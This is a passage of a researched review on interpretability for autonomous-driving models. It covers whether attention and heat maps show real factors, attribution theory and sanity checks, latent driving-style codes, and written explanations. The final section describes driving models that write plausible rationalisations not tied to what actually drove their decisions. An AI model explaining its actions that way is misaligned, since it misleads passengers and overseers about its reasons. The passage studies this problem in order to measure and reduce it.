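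On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention identified the one relevant object 98.3% of the time. With two relevant objects on a multi-lane road, it identified only 48.6% of them. Both figures come from the best method for finding relevant objects at its most sensitive setting, which also produced many false alarms. Even at a much stricter setting, when attention singled out one object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. At intersections, the figure was about 50%. In one example, attention highlighted a car ahead that was leaving the intersection but missed one crossing the planner's path.

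Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from the training data. PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly ahead, so its attention tends to fall on that vehicle even when the vehicle is moving too fast to affect the driving. They also set a high threshold for relevance, counting an object only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They did this because reordering the list of objects could cause changes almost that large. Some of the objects they classed as irrelevant may therefore have had smaller effects.

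### Erasing objects from camera images

Most driving models work from images, where deleting an object is harder. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to replace objects with realistic background, which avoids the unnatural black patches of Kim and Canny's filter. They erased about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes and reran Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. They gave the model one still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras, so the results may not match its normal behaviour.

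Some results were sensible. Erasing a red traffic light moved the average trajectory by 0.758 metres, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. But oddly, the most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 generates trajectories partly at random, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. A display that showed the most influential object could therefore show a different one on each run. Panda and colleagues attribute the problem partly to overlapping cues. For example, a pedestrian on the crosswalk and two red lights are all reasons to stop, so erasing one of them may change little.

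Their results also show that a filter based on accuracy, which keeps only objects whose removal makes the prediction worse, would miss many influential ones. Erasing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Among the objects with the largest influence, the size of the shift had almost no relationship to whether accuracy improved.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, deal with overlapping cues by testing sets of regions across six cameras. They give a set S the score

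F(S) = −a × (change in trajectory if only S remains) + b × (change in trajectory if S is removed)

where a and b set the importance of the two parts. A lane line that is enough to steer by on its own does well on the first part, even if removing it changes nothing because another line is still visible. The method builds up the set step by step, choosing large regions before smaller ones inside them.

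Yang and colleagues then used the maps to predict errors in three driving models. They summarised each map by how concentrated it was, reasoning that a plan that depends on a small part of the scene is fragile. When one plan would hit an obstacle and another would not, risk scores based on this summary were higher for the colliding plan about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores based on the number and arrangement of objects in view were right only 55% to 64% of the time. The result held up on scenes left out of the fitting, although it doesn't establish that narrow reliance causes the collisions. Each map took between about 3 and 21 minutes to calculate, so the method can help engineers review recordings but is too slow to warn a passenger during a drive.

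Researchers can also use attention to control a driving model. Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, increased the attention on selected road users in Alpamayo 1, also known as Alpamayo-R1, without retraining it. In 50 simulated lane changes, the trajectory moved further as they added more attention. The shift was 2.0 centimetres when they changed only the first 8 layers and 67.6 centimetres when they changed all 36. Attention therefore affects the trajectory in this model, but the car's planned path tended to move towards the road user that received the extra attention, which is a problem for anyone who reads a bright region in an attention map as a sign of caution.

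## How can one test whether a heat map shows the real factors?

Two correctly calculated heat maps of the same braking decision can disagree, because attribution methods measure different things. One must therefore know what a map measures before testing whether it is right.

### How the main methods work

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the method takes little compute. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a car is already braking as hard as it can, making the pedestrian slightly fainter changes nothing and the gradient is close to zero, even though erasing the pedestrian would release the brakes. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by covering the whole change from a blank image to the real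 one. SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of gradient maps by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the network's last filter layer. For feature map k, it averages the gradient of the output over all positions to get a weight, wₖ. The value at each place is then

max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where Aₖ is the response of filter k at that place. Suppose one filter responds to pedestrians and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to green lights and has a weight of −0.2. A place where the first filter responds with a strength of 4 gets a value of 2. A place where only the second responds gets a negative sum, which the formula replaces with zero. A map for braking would therefore leave out a green light that reduced the braking score. The map also has the low resolution of that last layer.

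LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The sum's coefficients are the attributions. For images, LIME switches whole regions on and off. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods, used 80 regions and 1,000 altered copies for its LIME maps.

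SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among the players who earned it. The Shapley value of a factor i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of factors, f(S) is the output when only the factors in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, add the factors one at a time in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when i arrives. With 20 factors there are already more than a million sets, so SHAP usually estimates the values. It also needs a rule for what "absent" means. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tables of data, uses 200 training examples as the background for that comparison.

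### One braking decision with two correct answers

Suppose a model's braking force depends on two factors as follows.

| Factors present | Braking force |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 6 |
| Wet road only | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

Two factors can be added in two orders. If the pedestrian comes first, it adds 6 and the wet road then adds 4. If the wet road comes first, it adds 0 and the pedestrian then adds 10. The pedestrian's Shapley value is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, and the wet road's is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The two values add up to the full force of 10.

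We could instead start with both factors and remove one at a time. Without the pedestrian the force falls from 10 to 0, a drop of 10. Without the wet road it falls from 10 to 6, a drop of 4. The drops add up to 14 rather than 10 because 4 units of the force need both factors, so removing either factor eliminates them.

Both calculations are correct. The Shapley values divide the force of 10 between the two factors, while the drops measure how much the force would fall if one of them were missing. A passenger who reads "wet road: 2" might expect a force of 8 on a dry road, but the car would brake with a force of 6.

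The other methods give one pair of numbers or the other, depending on their settings. The formula 6p + 4pw fits all four cases, where p (pedestrian) and w (wet road) are 1 if the factor is present and 0 if absent. Its gradient with both factors present is 10 for the pedestrian and 4 for the wet road. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline with neither factor, gives 8 and 2. LIME gives 8 and 2 if it weights the four cases equally, but 10 and 4 if it ignores the case with neither factor. A display that reports "importance" therefore has to specify what the number measures.

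### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have two properties that make them look trustworthy. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for some baseline. *GRALIS* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM is not complete. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are also linear, which means roughly that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

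An attribution from a complete method may not show whether a small change in a factor would raise or lower the output. Suppose a car's braking model has one input, the distance to a pedestrian, and gives a force of 8 at 20 metres and a baseline force of 3. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, 8 − 3 = 5, to distance. Two versions of the model could share these values, yet one could brake harder and the other more gently if the pedestrian came a metre closer. Distance has an attribution of 5 in both, so the attribution can't distinguish them. Linearity extends the argument to one factor among many.

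The theorem requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, so that it includes models whose outputs bend in this way. Neural networks easily meet that requirement. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on most trained networks. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they do give the right direction for a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, that means moving the pedestrian a metre closer and measuring the braking force.

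*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes the theorem for relying on complicated functions and suggesting no way forward. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can succeed. In the braking example, we could assign 6 to the pedestrian, 0 to the wet road and 4 to the two together. Adding the numbers that apply then gives the right force in all four cases. The drawback is that the explanation can become long, since 20 factors form 190 pairs, not counting larger groups.

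Correlated features cause another problem. In recordings, wet roads and running windscreen wipers nearly always occur together, so one network could rely mainly on the road and another, equally accurate, mainly on the wipers. A faithful ranking would put the road first for one network and the wipers first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking that has to put every pair of features in order cannot be both faithful and stable, meaning the same from one such network to the next. This matters little to a passenger in a car with one fixed network, but more to a regulator who approves a display and then receives a retrained network every month.

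### Scrambling the network

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back towards the image. They did this to a large image classifier in 17 stages, recalculating the maps at each one. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

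Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed the first, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The maps looked sharp and convincing, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

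The Integrated Gradients map still showed a bird's outline after several stages of scrambling, but its pattern of positive and negative values lost all relation to the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the digit shows up whatever the network has learned. Many displays show only the size of each value, not its sign, which hides the part of the map that depended on the network.

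NVIDIA's VisualBackProp would fail part of the first test by design, because it ignores PilotNet's last three layers.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that passing the test is a minimum requirement. A program that turned the network's weights into a random pattern of coloured dots would explain nothing, yet it would pass because changing the weights would change the dots.

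Failing the weight test isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one bird on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the bird, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. This supports using guided backpropagation on tasks with competing objects, but it doesn't justify relying on maps that stayed the same when the network changed, since an engineer looking for a fault in a network needs a map that would change.

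The concern about edges and bright shapes is still current. *Feature salience* (2026) compared five attribution methods with two baselines that ignore the model, on images with added watermarks or altered brightness. It concluded that the explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how useful it is for the task.

### Deleting the highlighted parts

A deletion test checks a heat map by removing pixels from the image, starting with the most highlighted, and recording the network's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so confidence should likewise rise quickly if the map is faithful. Kim and Canny's causal filter relied on the same principle, blacking out one region at a time.

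The main objection is that an image full of black patches is unlike any in the network's training data. If confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or the patches themselves.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They tested attribution methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or blocking the network's attention to them so that they never entered the calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. "Random" means deleting patches in random order.

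| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as chance, probably because the black was far darker than anything in the scans, so random patches damaged the prediction almost as much as well-chosen ones. When attention was blocked instead, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance. Someone who ran only the black-patch test would have concluded that none of the maps were useful.

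Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from computing its map for a specific answer. Averaging its maps over all three diagnoses raised its score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random score of 0.512. For a car, this suggests calculating separate maps for braking and steering left. The study covers only one network, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly, but the effect of the black patches is large enough to cast doubt on deletion scores reported without a random baseline.

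Researchers have tried to address the problem of unnatural images by also deleting the highlighted pixels from the training data and retraining the network. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind in which several methods did little better than random rankings. But the retrained network may learn to use features that the original ignored.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training the original model on inputs with parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help with a network already trained without gaps. Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, also argues that gradients can mislead because people usually want to know the effect of removing something, and a gradient predicts that only if the model's response is nearly linear.

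### Where the methods stand now

Recent benchmarks show that a heat map can locate an object accurately without accurately showing what the network used to recognise it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people cannot mark the right answer for an attribution the way they can mark an object's location, because the evidence is inside the model. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map should highlight the water, but a test based on the boat's outline would give that map a low score.

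*Playing the network backward* reports both kinds of test. Its pointing test counts how often the map's highest value falls on the labelled object. Its pixel-flipping test resembles deletion, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Pointing (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping, longer version (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.635 | 5.83 |
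| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 5.99 |

Of these four methods, LIME was by far the best at pointing to the object but scored worst on pixel-flipping. Its pixel-flipping score was so close to the plain gradient's that the difference means little. SmoothGrad's lead on pixel-flipping was much clearer.

More faithful methods can also be slower and less stable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studied networks that outline objects. A method that removes regions and measures the effect did best on the deletion test, which is unsurprising because the test works in a similar way. A gradient method was faster and more stable. A combination of the two beat the gradient method on deletion in all 17 completed comparisons but was slower. The insertion test ranked the methods differently and tended to favour broad maps.

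Progress on models that handle both images and text has been steady but modest. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested its own method on a model with about 3 billion parameters, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On one dataset, the method's deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best method's after removing 5% of the pixels, and 2.57% lower after removing 30%. The paper measured these scores against a blank image, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies.

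### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to avoid some of these problems because they are part of the network's own calculation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that they still fail as explanations. The paper mainly studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word with a running memory, on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

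Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, it should broadly agree with other measures of importance. They compared it with gradients using a correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. A much simpler network that treats each word separately averaged about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suggest that the running memory causes the low agreement, since the network's record for one word may contain information from all the others. Kim and Canny's steering network had the same difficulty, since its cells could depend on a large part of the image.

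Jain and Wallace also expected that changing the attention would change the prediction. In one negative review, the network's attention fell largely on the word "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same. A heat map of those weights would highlight a different word for the same output. Shuffling the weights at random also had little effect in many cases. Records of patients with diabetes were one exception, because a few words there strongly indicated the answer and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

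Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights with parts that learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced those weights directly, separately for each review. Reviews in this collection average 179 words, so many different sets of weights can produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

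They then ran a fairer version of the test by training whole networks to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, such a network matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights, although these could not differ as much as the weights chosen by hand. They also gave every word equal weight instead of using attention, and performance barely dropped on two news tasks, so those tasks cannot settle the question.

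Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention comes from giving the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The original weights therefore picked out words useful for the task. This does not show that the original network's predictions depended on those words, because the network trained to attend differently predicted just as well. They concede that their results should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

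Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a middle position by changing attention weights in trained text classifiers. Higher weights tended to affect the output more, but gradients often predicted the effect better. Poolpol and colleagues' MRI results fit this pattern. When patches were removed by blocking attention, a map of last-layer attention scored 0.407 on deletion, better than chance (0.512) but worse than Grad-CAM (0.336).

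Some researchers still defend attention as partial evidence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences of a legal case led a model to predict that a law applies, and tests the display by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. Attention was much less informative in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which measured a language model's attention to a word in an instruction not to use that word. The average was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't, so an attention heat map would have looked almost the same in both cases.

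## Can a system discover driving styles and display them as factors?

A heat map can highlight the car ahead, but it can't show that a driving model tends to follow too closely, because that tendency is part of a driving style, which has no location in the image. Researchers have tried to capture styles with latent codes. Unlike concepts learned from labels, these don't require anyone to name the factors first. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) described an early system of this kind, which learned from a human driving in a simulator.

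### Learning to drive by imitation

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert to train a policy, the part of the model that chooses an action in each situation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded frame. Its main weakness is that small errors build up once the car is in situations the recordings don't cover (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*).

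Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, lets the policy practise in a simulator. A second network, the discriminator, receives a situation s and an action a, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that the action came from the policy rather than the human. Training alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the discriminator to increase the following quantity, where E means an average, and the other adjusts the policy to decrease it:

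E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_human[log(1 − D(s, a))]

The policy therefore improves by driving in ways that the discriminator mistakes for human driving.

Neither method separates styles. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a slow car on the left and half on the right. A policy that minimises its average steering error would steer between the two, straight into the slow car. A good discriminator would detect this, but GAIL's objective still doesn't reward keeping the two manoeuvres apart. In a passing test by Li and colleagues, GAIL's car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. The discriminator scores one moment at a time, so it could score most moments as human even though no human had driven that way.

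### A code that the policy has to use

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, the code c. Before each practice run, the system picks a code at random and keeps it until the run ends. With two codes, one might come to mean passing on the left and the other passing on the right. But a policy could satisfy the discriminator while ignoring c, so Li and colleagues added a third network, Q, which guesses the code from the driving. Training rewards the policy for making the code easier to guess, by increasing

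L = E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c)

Q(c | s, a) is the probability that Q assigns to the true code, given a situation and an action. H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the car drive. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the driving, which is how much the driving reveals about the code.

For two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If Q always gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the average logarithm is ln 0.9 = −0.105, and L is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588. If the code doesn't affect how the car drives, the best Q can do is give each code a probability of 0.5, so the average logarithm is −0.693 and L is 0. The true mutual information can be higher than L, because the two codes might produce differences in driving that Q hasn't learned to detect.

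Any detectable difference between codes can increase L, whether or not it means anything to a person. For example, a policy could increase L by wobbling the steering slightly under one code. The discriminator discourages this because the human didn't drive that way, so the codes tend to represent differences that exist in the recordings.

Because the code is an input, engineers can test its influence by running the same scene twice and changing only the code. This makes its influence easier to check than that of a region on a heat map. But the code is a weak reason for the car's behavior, since InfoGAIL's car passes on the left because the system randomly drew the code for doing so.

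### What the codes came to mean

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL in TORCS, a racing simulator, on turning and on passing another car. Each task had 80 human trajectories of 100 frames each. The policy received camera images along with the car's speed, recent actions and damage. The two codes came to correspond to the inside and outside lanes in the turning task, and to passing on the left and right in the passing task.

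They also used Q to identify the manoeuvre in the human recordings. It was right for 81.9% of the passing frames and nearly all the turning frames. K-means, a standard method for grouping similar data without labels, was right for 55.4% of the passing frames, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained with labels reached 90.8%. These figures measure how well each method recognises a human's manoeuvre. The system doesn't need to infer the code for its own driving, because it selects that code itself.

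In another often-cited result from *InfoGAIL*, the system drove an average distance of 1,227 before a collision, compared with 1,204 for the human. Those runs came from a separate test of training techniques and used no latent code. The system also received an extra reward for driving fast. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about whether displaying a style makes the system drive worse.

### Different factors from the same recordings

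Li and colleagues chose recordings that contained two manoeuvres and gave the model two codes. People still had to name the codes afterwards. The matching of codes to manoeuvres is arbitrary, so retraining could swap them, and a display that kept the old names would then show the wrong name every time.

Ordinary recordings vary in several ways at once. Suppose there are four equally common types of driver: fast and close to the car ahead, fast and far, slow and close, and slow and far. A model with two codes could divide them by speed or by distance, or it could group the fast, close drivers with the slow, distant ones. If Q could identify the code perfectly, L would reach its maximum of 0.693 in all three cases, even though the last grouping has no ordinary name.

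Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for models with several independent, continuous factors. Suppose drivers' preferred speed x and following distance y vary independently, and both follow a standard bell curve. We can define two new factors:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

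The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model built on them can reproduce exactly the same recordings. But turning up u increases speed and following distance together. We can't tell from the recordings which pair of factors is right. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist, and not only for bell curves.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a single discrete code like InfoGAIL's, and it leaves open whether good assumptions about the model and the data could favour the right factors. To test this in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The images were much simpler than traffic, but a developer with several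 trained style models would face the same problem choosing between them.

### Keeping to one driver's style

If a car takes over from a person and uses a randomly chosen code, a cautious driver might get an aggressive car. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) introduced Burn-InfoGAIL, which solves this problem by inferring the code from a stretch of the person's own driving, the "burn-in" demonstration. Q predicts a code for each moment of the demonstration, and the system uses the most common prediction for the rest of the drive.

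This creates a shortcut during training, because Q now both supplies the code at the start and predicts it afterwards. If Q always chooses code 3, its predictions are always right but the code carries no information. This happened in the experiments until Kuefler and Kochenderfer added a strong reward for using all the codes. With four codes, the entropy is 0 if Q always chooses the same one and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 if it uses them equally often. The reward assumes that all styles are equally common, which may not be true of real traffic.

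The test used a simulated oval track, and the "experts" were rule-based programs of four types (aggressive, speeder, tailgating and passive), matching the four combinations of speed and distance above. Kuefler and Kochenderfer compared the codes with the true types using adjusted mutual information, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16, while a classifier trained with labels scored 0.95. The recordings therefore contained enough information to identify the styles almost perfectly, but the unsupervised methods recovered much less of it. One of Burn-InfoGAIL's codes produced aggressive driving and another passive driving, but the other two were mostly in between, so a dashboard that gave each code one of the four names would often have been wrong.

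The experiment also gives some evidence about performance. The table shows the percentage of time each model spent in three kinds of trouble over 1,000 simulated drives. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is an earlier model that also infers a style from past driving, but it was trained without a simulator.

| Model | Off the road | Colliding | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
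| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL, no code | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| VAE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Burn-InfoGAIL spent less than half as much time off the road as GAIL and about as much time colliding. It also stayed closest to the expert's speed and position over 30 seconds. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards an average. The code did not make driving worse overall, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GAIL received no burn-in demonstration.

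### Styles from real traffic

Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025), using recordings of thousands of real drivers at four US locations. They trained a network to give similar codes to two excerpts from the same vehicle's journey and different codes to excerpts from different vehicles. The network then rounds each code to one of 256 styles. To simulate a driver, the system infers a style from the first half second of driving and keeps it.

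In simulation, this model crashed in 4.0% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a similar model that received the same half second but had no separate style code. Its trajectories were also closer to the human ones. Drawing the style at random raised the average crash rate to 7.2%, although that figure was very uncertain. The benefit seems to come from choosing a style that suits the driver and situation, rather than from just having a code.

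Kujanpää and colleagues wanted realistic simulated traffic, so they did not need to name the 256 styles or display them. A version with 64 styles did about as well, but 64 would still be a lot to show on a dashboard. It is also unclear how much of each code describes the driver. Two excerpts from one journey share the same traffic, so the network could match them partly by recognising the traffic.

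Other recent work has the same difficulty naming what it finds. *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) applied a similar mutual-information bound to the movements of a four-legged robot. It concluded that the correspondence between code and style "cannot be determined", and left a higher-level controller to choose the code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) grouped features inside a driving network by which ones tended to be active together. The groups separated left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead, but the paper named them afterwards, by a majority vote over the scenes that activated them.

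### Choosing the meaning in advance

Another approach is to decide what a style setting should mean before training. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a slider that runs from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). They argue that ordinary latent codes make poor controls because turning one up doesn't steadily increase any quality a driver would recognise.

Their training uses hand-written rules to decide which of two recorded actions is more aggressive. Higher speed and more throttle count as aggressive, as do driving close to another vehicle and moving away from the lane line near one. The model learns a style value V that fits these rankings:

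P(A is more aggressive than B) = e^V(A) / [e^V(A) + e^V(B)]

If V is 2 for one action and 1 for another, the model assigns a 73% probability that the first is more aggressive. A separate latent code represents differences unrelated to aggressiveness, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout.

In 20 simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 83.4% for a similar model without a style value. Results varied by 15 to 20 percentage points between scenarios, so this is weak evidence of an improvement, but there is no sign that the style value made driving worse. Removing the separate latent code reduced completion to 62.1%, so a single readable style value was not enough to capture what the policy needed to learn from the recordings.

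The slider's meaning is clear only in that rules define it. Liu and colleagues used the model's own style values to test how well the slider reproduced human styles, so the test could not reveal a poor definition of aggressiveness. They also acknowledge that one setting may feel different in different places. The same value could mean accelerating hard from a standstill but turning slowly at an intersection. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) replaces hand-written style formulas with a learned model that converts trajectories into style values, then adjusts the driving model towards one person's style.

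A slider also doesn't show how its setting affects a particular scene. *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) displays this effect as a cost map, an overhead view of the areas the car should avoid or prefer. The planner uses this map when choosing a trajectory, so the map is part of the computation. In one example, the conservative setting enlarged the high-cost areas around nearby vehicles and the aggressive setting shrank them.

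Qiu and colleagues measured performance on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark whose score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision. The full model scored 89.07 out of 100 and a version without style conditioning scored 89.14, so the style input barely lowered the score. The similar scores could also mean that the setting rarely changed the car's path, and they point out that the benchmark doesn't test whether the map matches the requested style.

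### Is it the driver or the traffic?

The *StyleDrive* benchmark (2025) labels driving styles in advance as "aggressive", "normal" or "conservative". Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined these labels in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and found that they mostly reflected speed and circumstances. A car stuck in a queue, for example, looks conservative whoever is driving it, and in 77.5% of the "conservative" scenes the car was moving at less than 2 metres per second.

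To separate style from traffic, Zheng and colleagues compared different drivers in the same scenes. Their drivers were mostly existing driving models rather than people. They trained a small add-on to imitate each of six such models, then measured how the add-on shifted the main model's internal representation of a scene. A strength setting α controls how much of the shift to apply:

representation used = base representation + α × shift

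The table shows the effect of the most aggressive style. The harshness score measures acceleration, braking and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). A score of 0 matches the human recordings.

| Strength α | Harshness | NAVSIM score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 91.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 92.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 94.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 94.7 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 94.1 |

All six styles and every tested blend scored at least 90, and the best blend reached 95.4. These scores are partly due to a filter that generates 16 possible trajectories and selects one based on how well it predicts each would do on measures like the benchmark's. With only four trajectories to choose from, the base model's score fell from 91.2 to 88.3. The filter may therefore be part of the reason that setting a style does little harm to performance, since it rejects the worst trajectories.

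The numbers on such a control would still need careful labelling. Moving the strength from 0 to 0.25 barely changes the driving, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 changes it a lot. Blends can be misleading too. The best one combined 60% of the most aggressive style (harshness 3.24) with 40% of a smooth one (harshness 0.05). Its measured harshness was 2.66, whereas a weighted average would give 1.96.

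The add-ons also failed to copy how much room the original models left around other road users. All six originals left more room than the human drivers did, while all six imitations left less. Zheng and colleagues treat their measure of closeness as preliminary. If it is right, a display that named a setting after the smooth model would describe the car's braking correctly but mislead a passenger about how close the car gets to other vehicles.

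## Do the reasons a driving model writes affect how it drives?

Unlike a style setting, which describes only how a car tends to drive, a written sentence can explain to a passenger why the car braked at a particular crosswalk. However, a model can learn to write sensible sentences about braking without using their content to decide when to brake.

### Explanations added to a steering network

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues addressed this problem in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), which built on Kim and Canny's attention maps. They created BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 driving clips with written descriptions of what the driver was doing and why. They then trained one network to control a car and another to describe in writing what the first was doing.

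Introspective explanations draw on the controller's internal state, while rationalisations draw only on its output. Suppose a car brakes because of its dashboard light while a pedestrian is in view. A rationalising network receives the video and the fact that the car is braking, so it will probably mention the pedestrian. An introspective network also receives information about which parts of the image the controller used, so it has some chance of finding the real reason.

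That information came from attention weights, which the controller and the network that wrote the sentences both calculated. Under "strong alignment", the writing network had to use the controller's weights. Under "weak alignment", it had its own weights, but training penalised it when they differed from the controller's.

Alignment makes both networks attend to the same places, but they may use different information from those places. If both attend to a crosswalk, the controller might be responding to the painted lines while the second network writes about a pedestrian. The second network also learned to write plausible explanations from sentences in which people explained how human drivers behaved.

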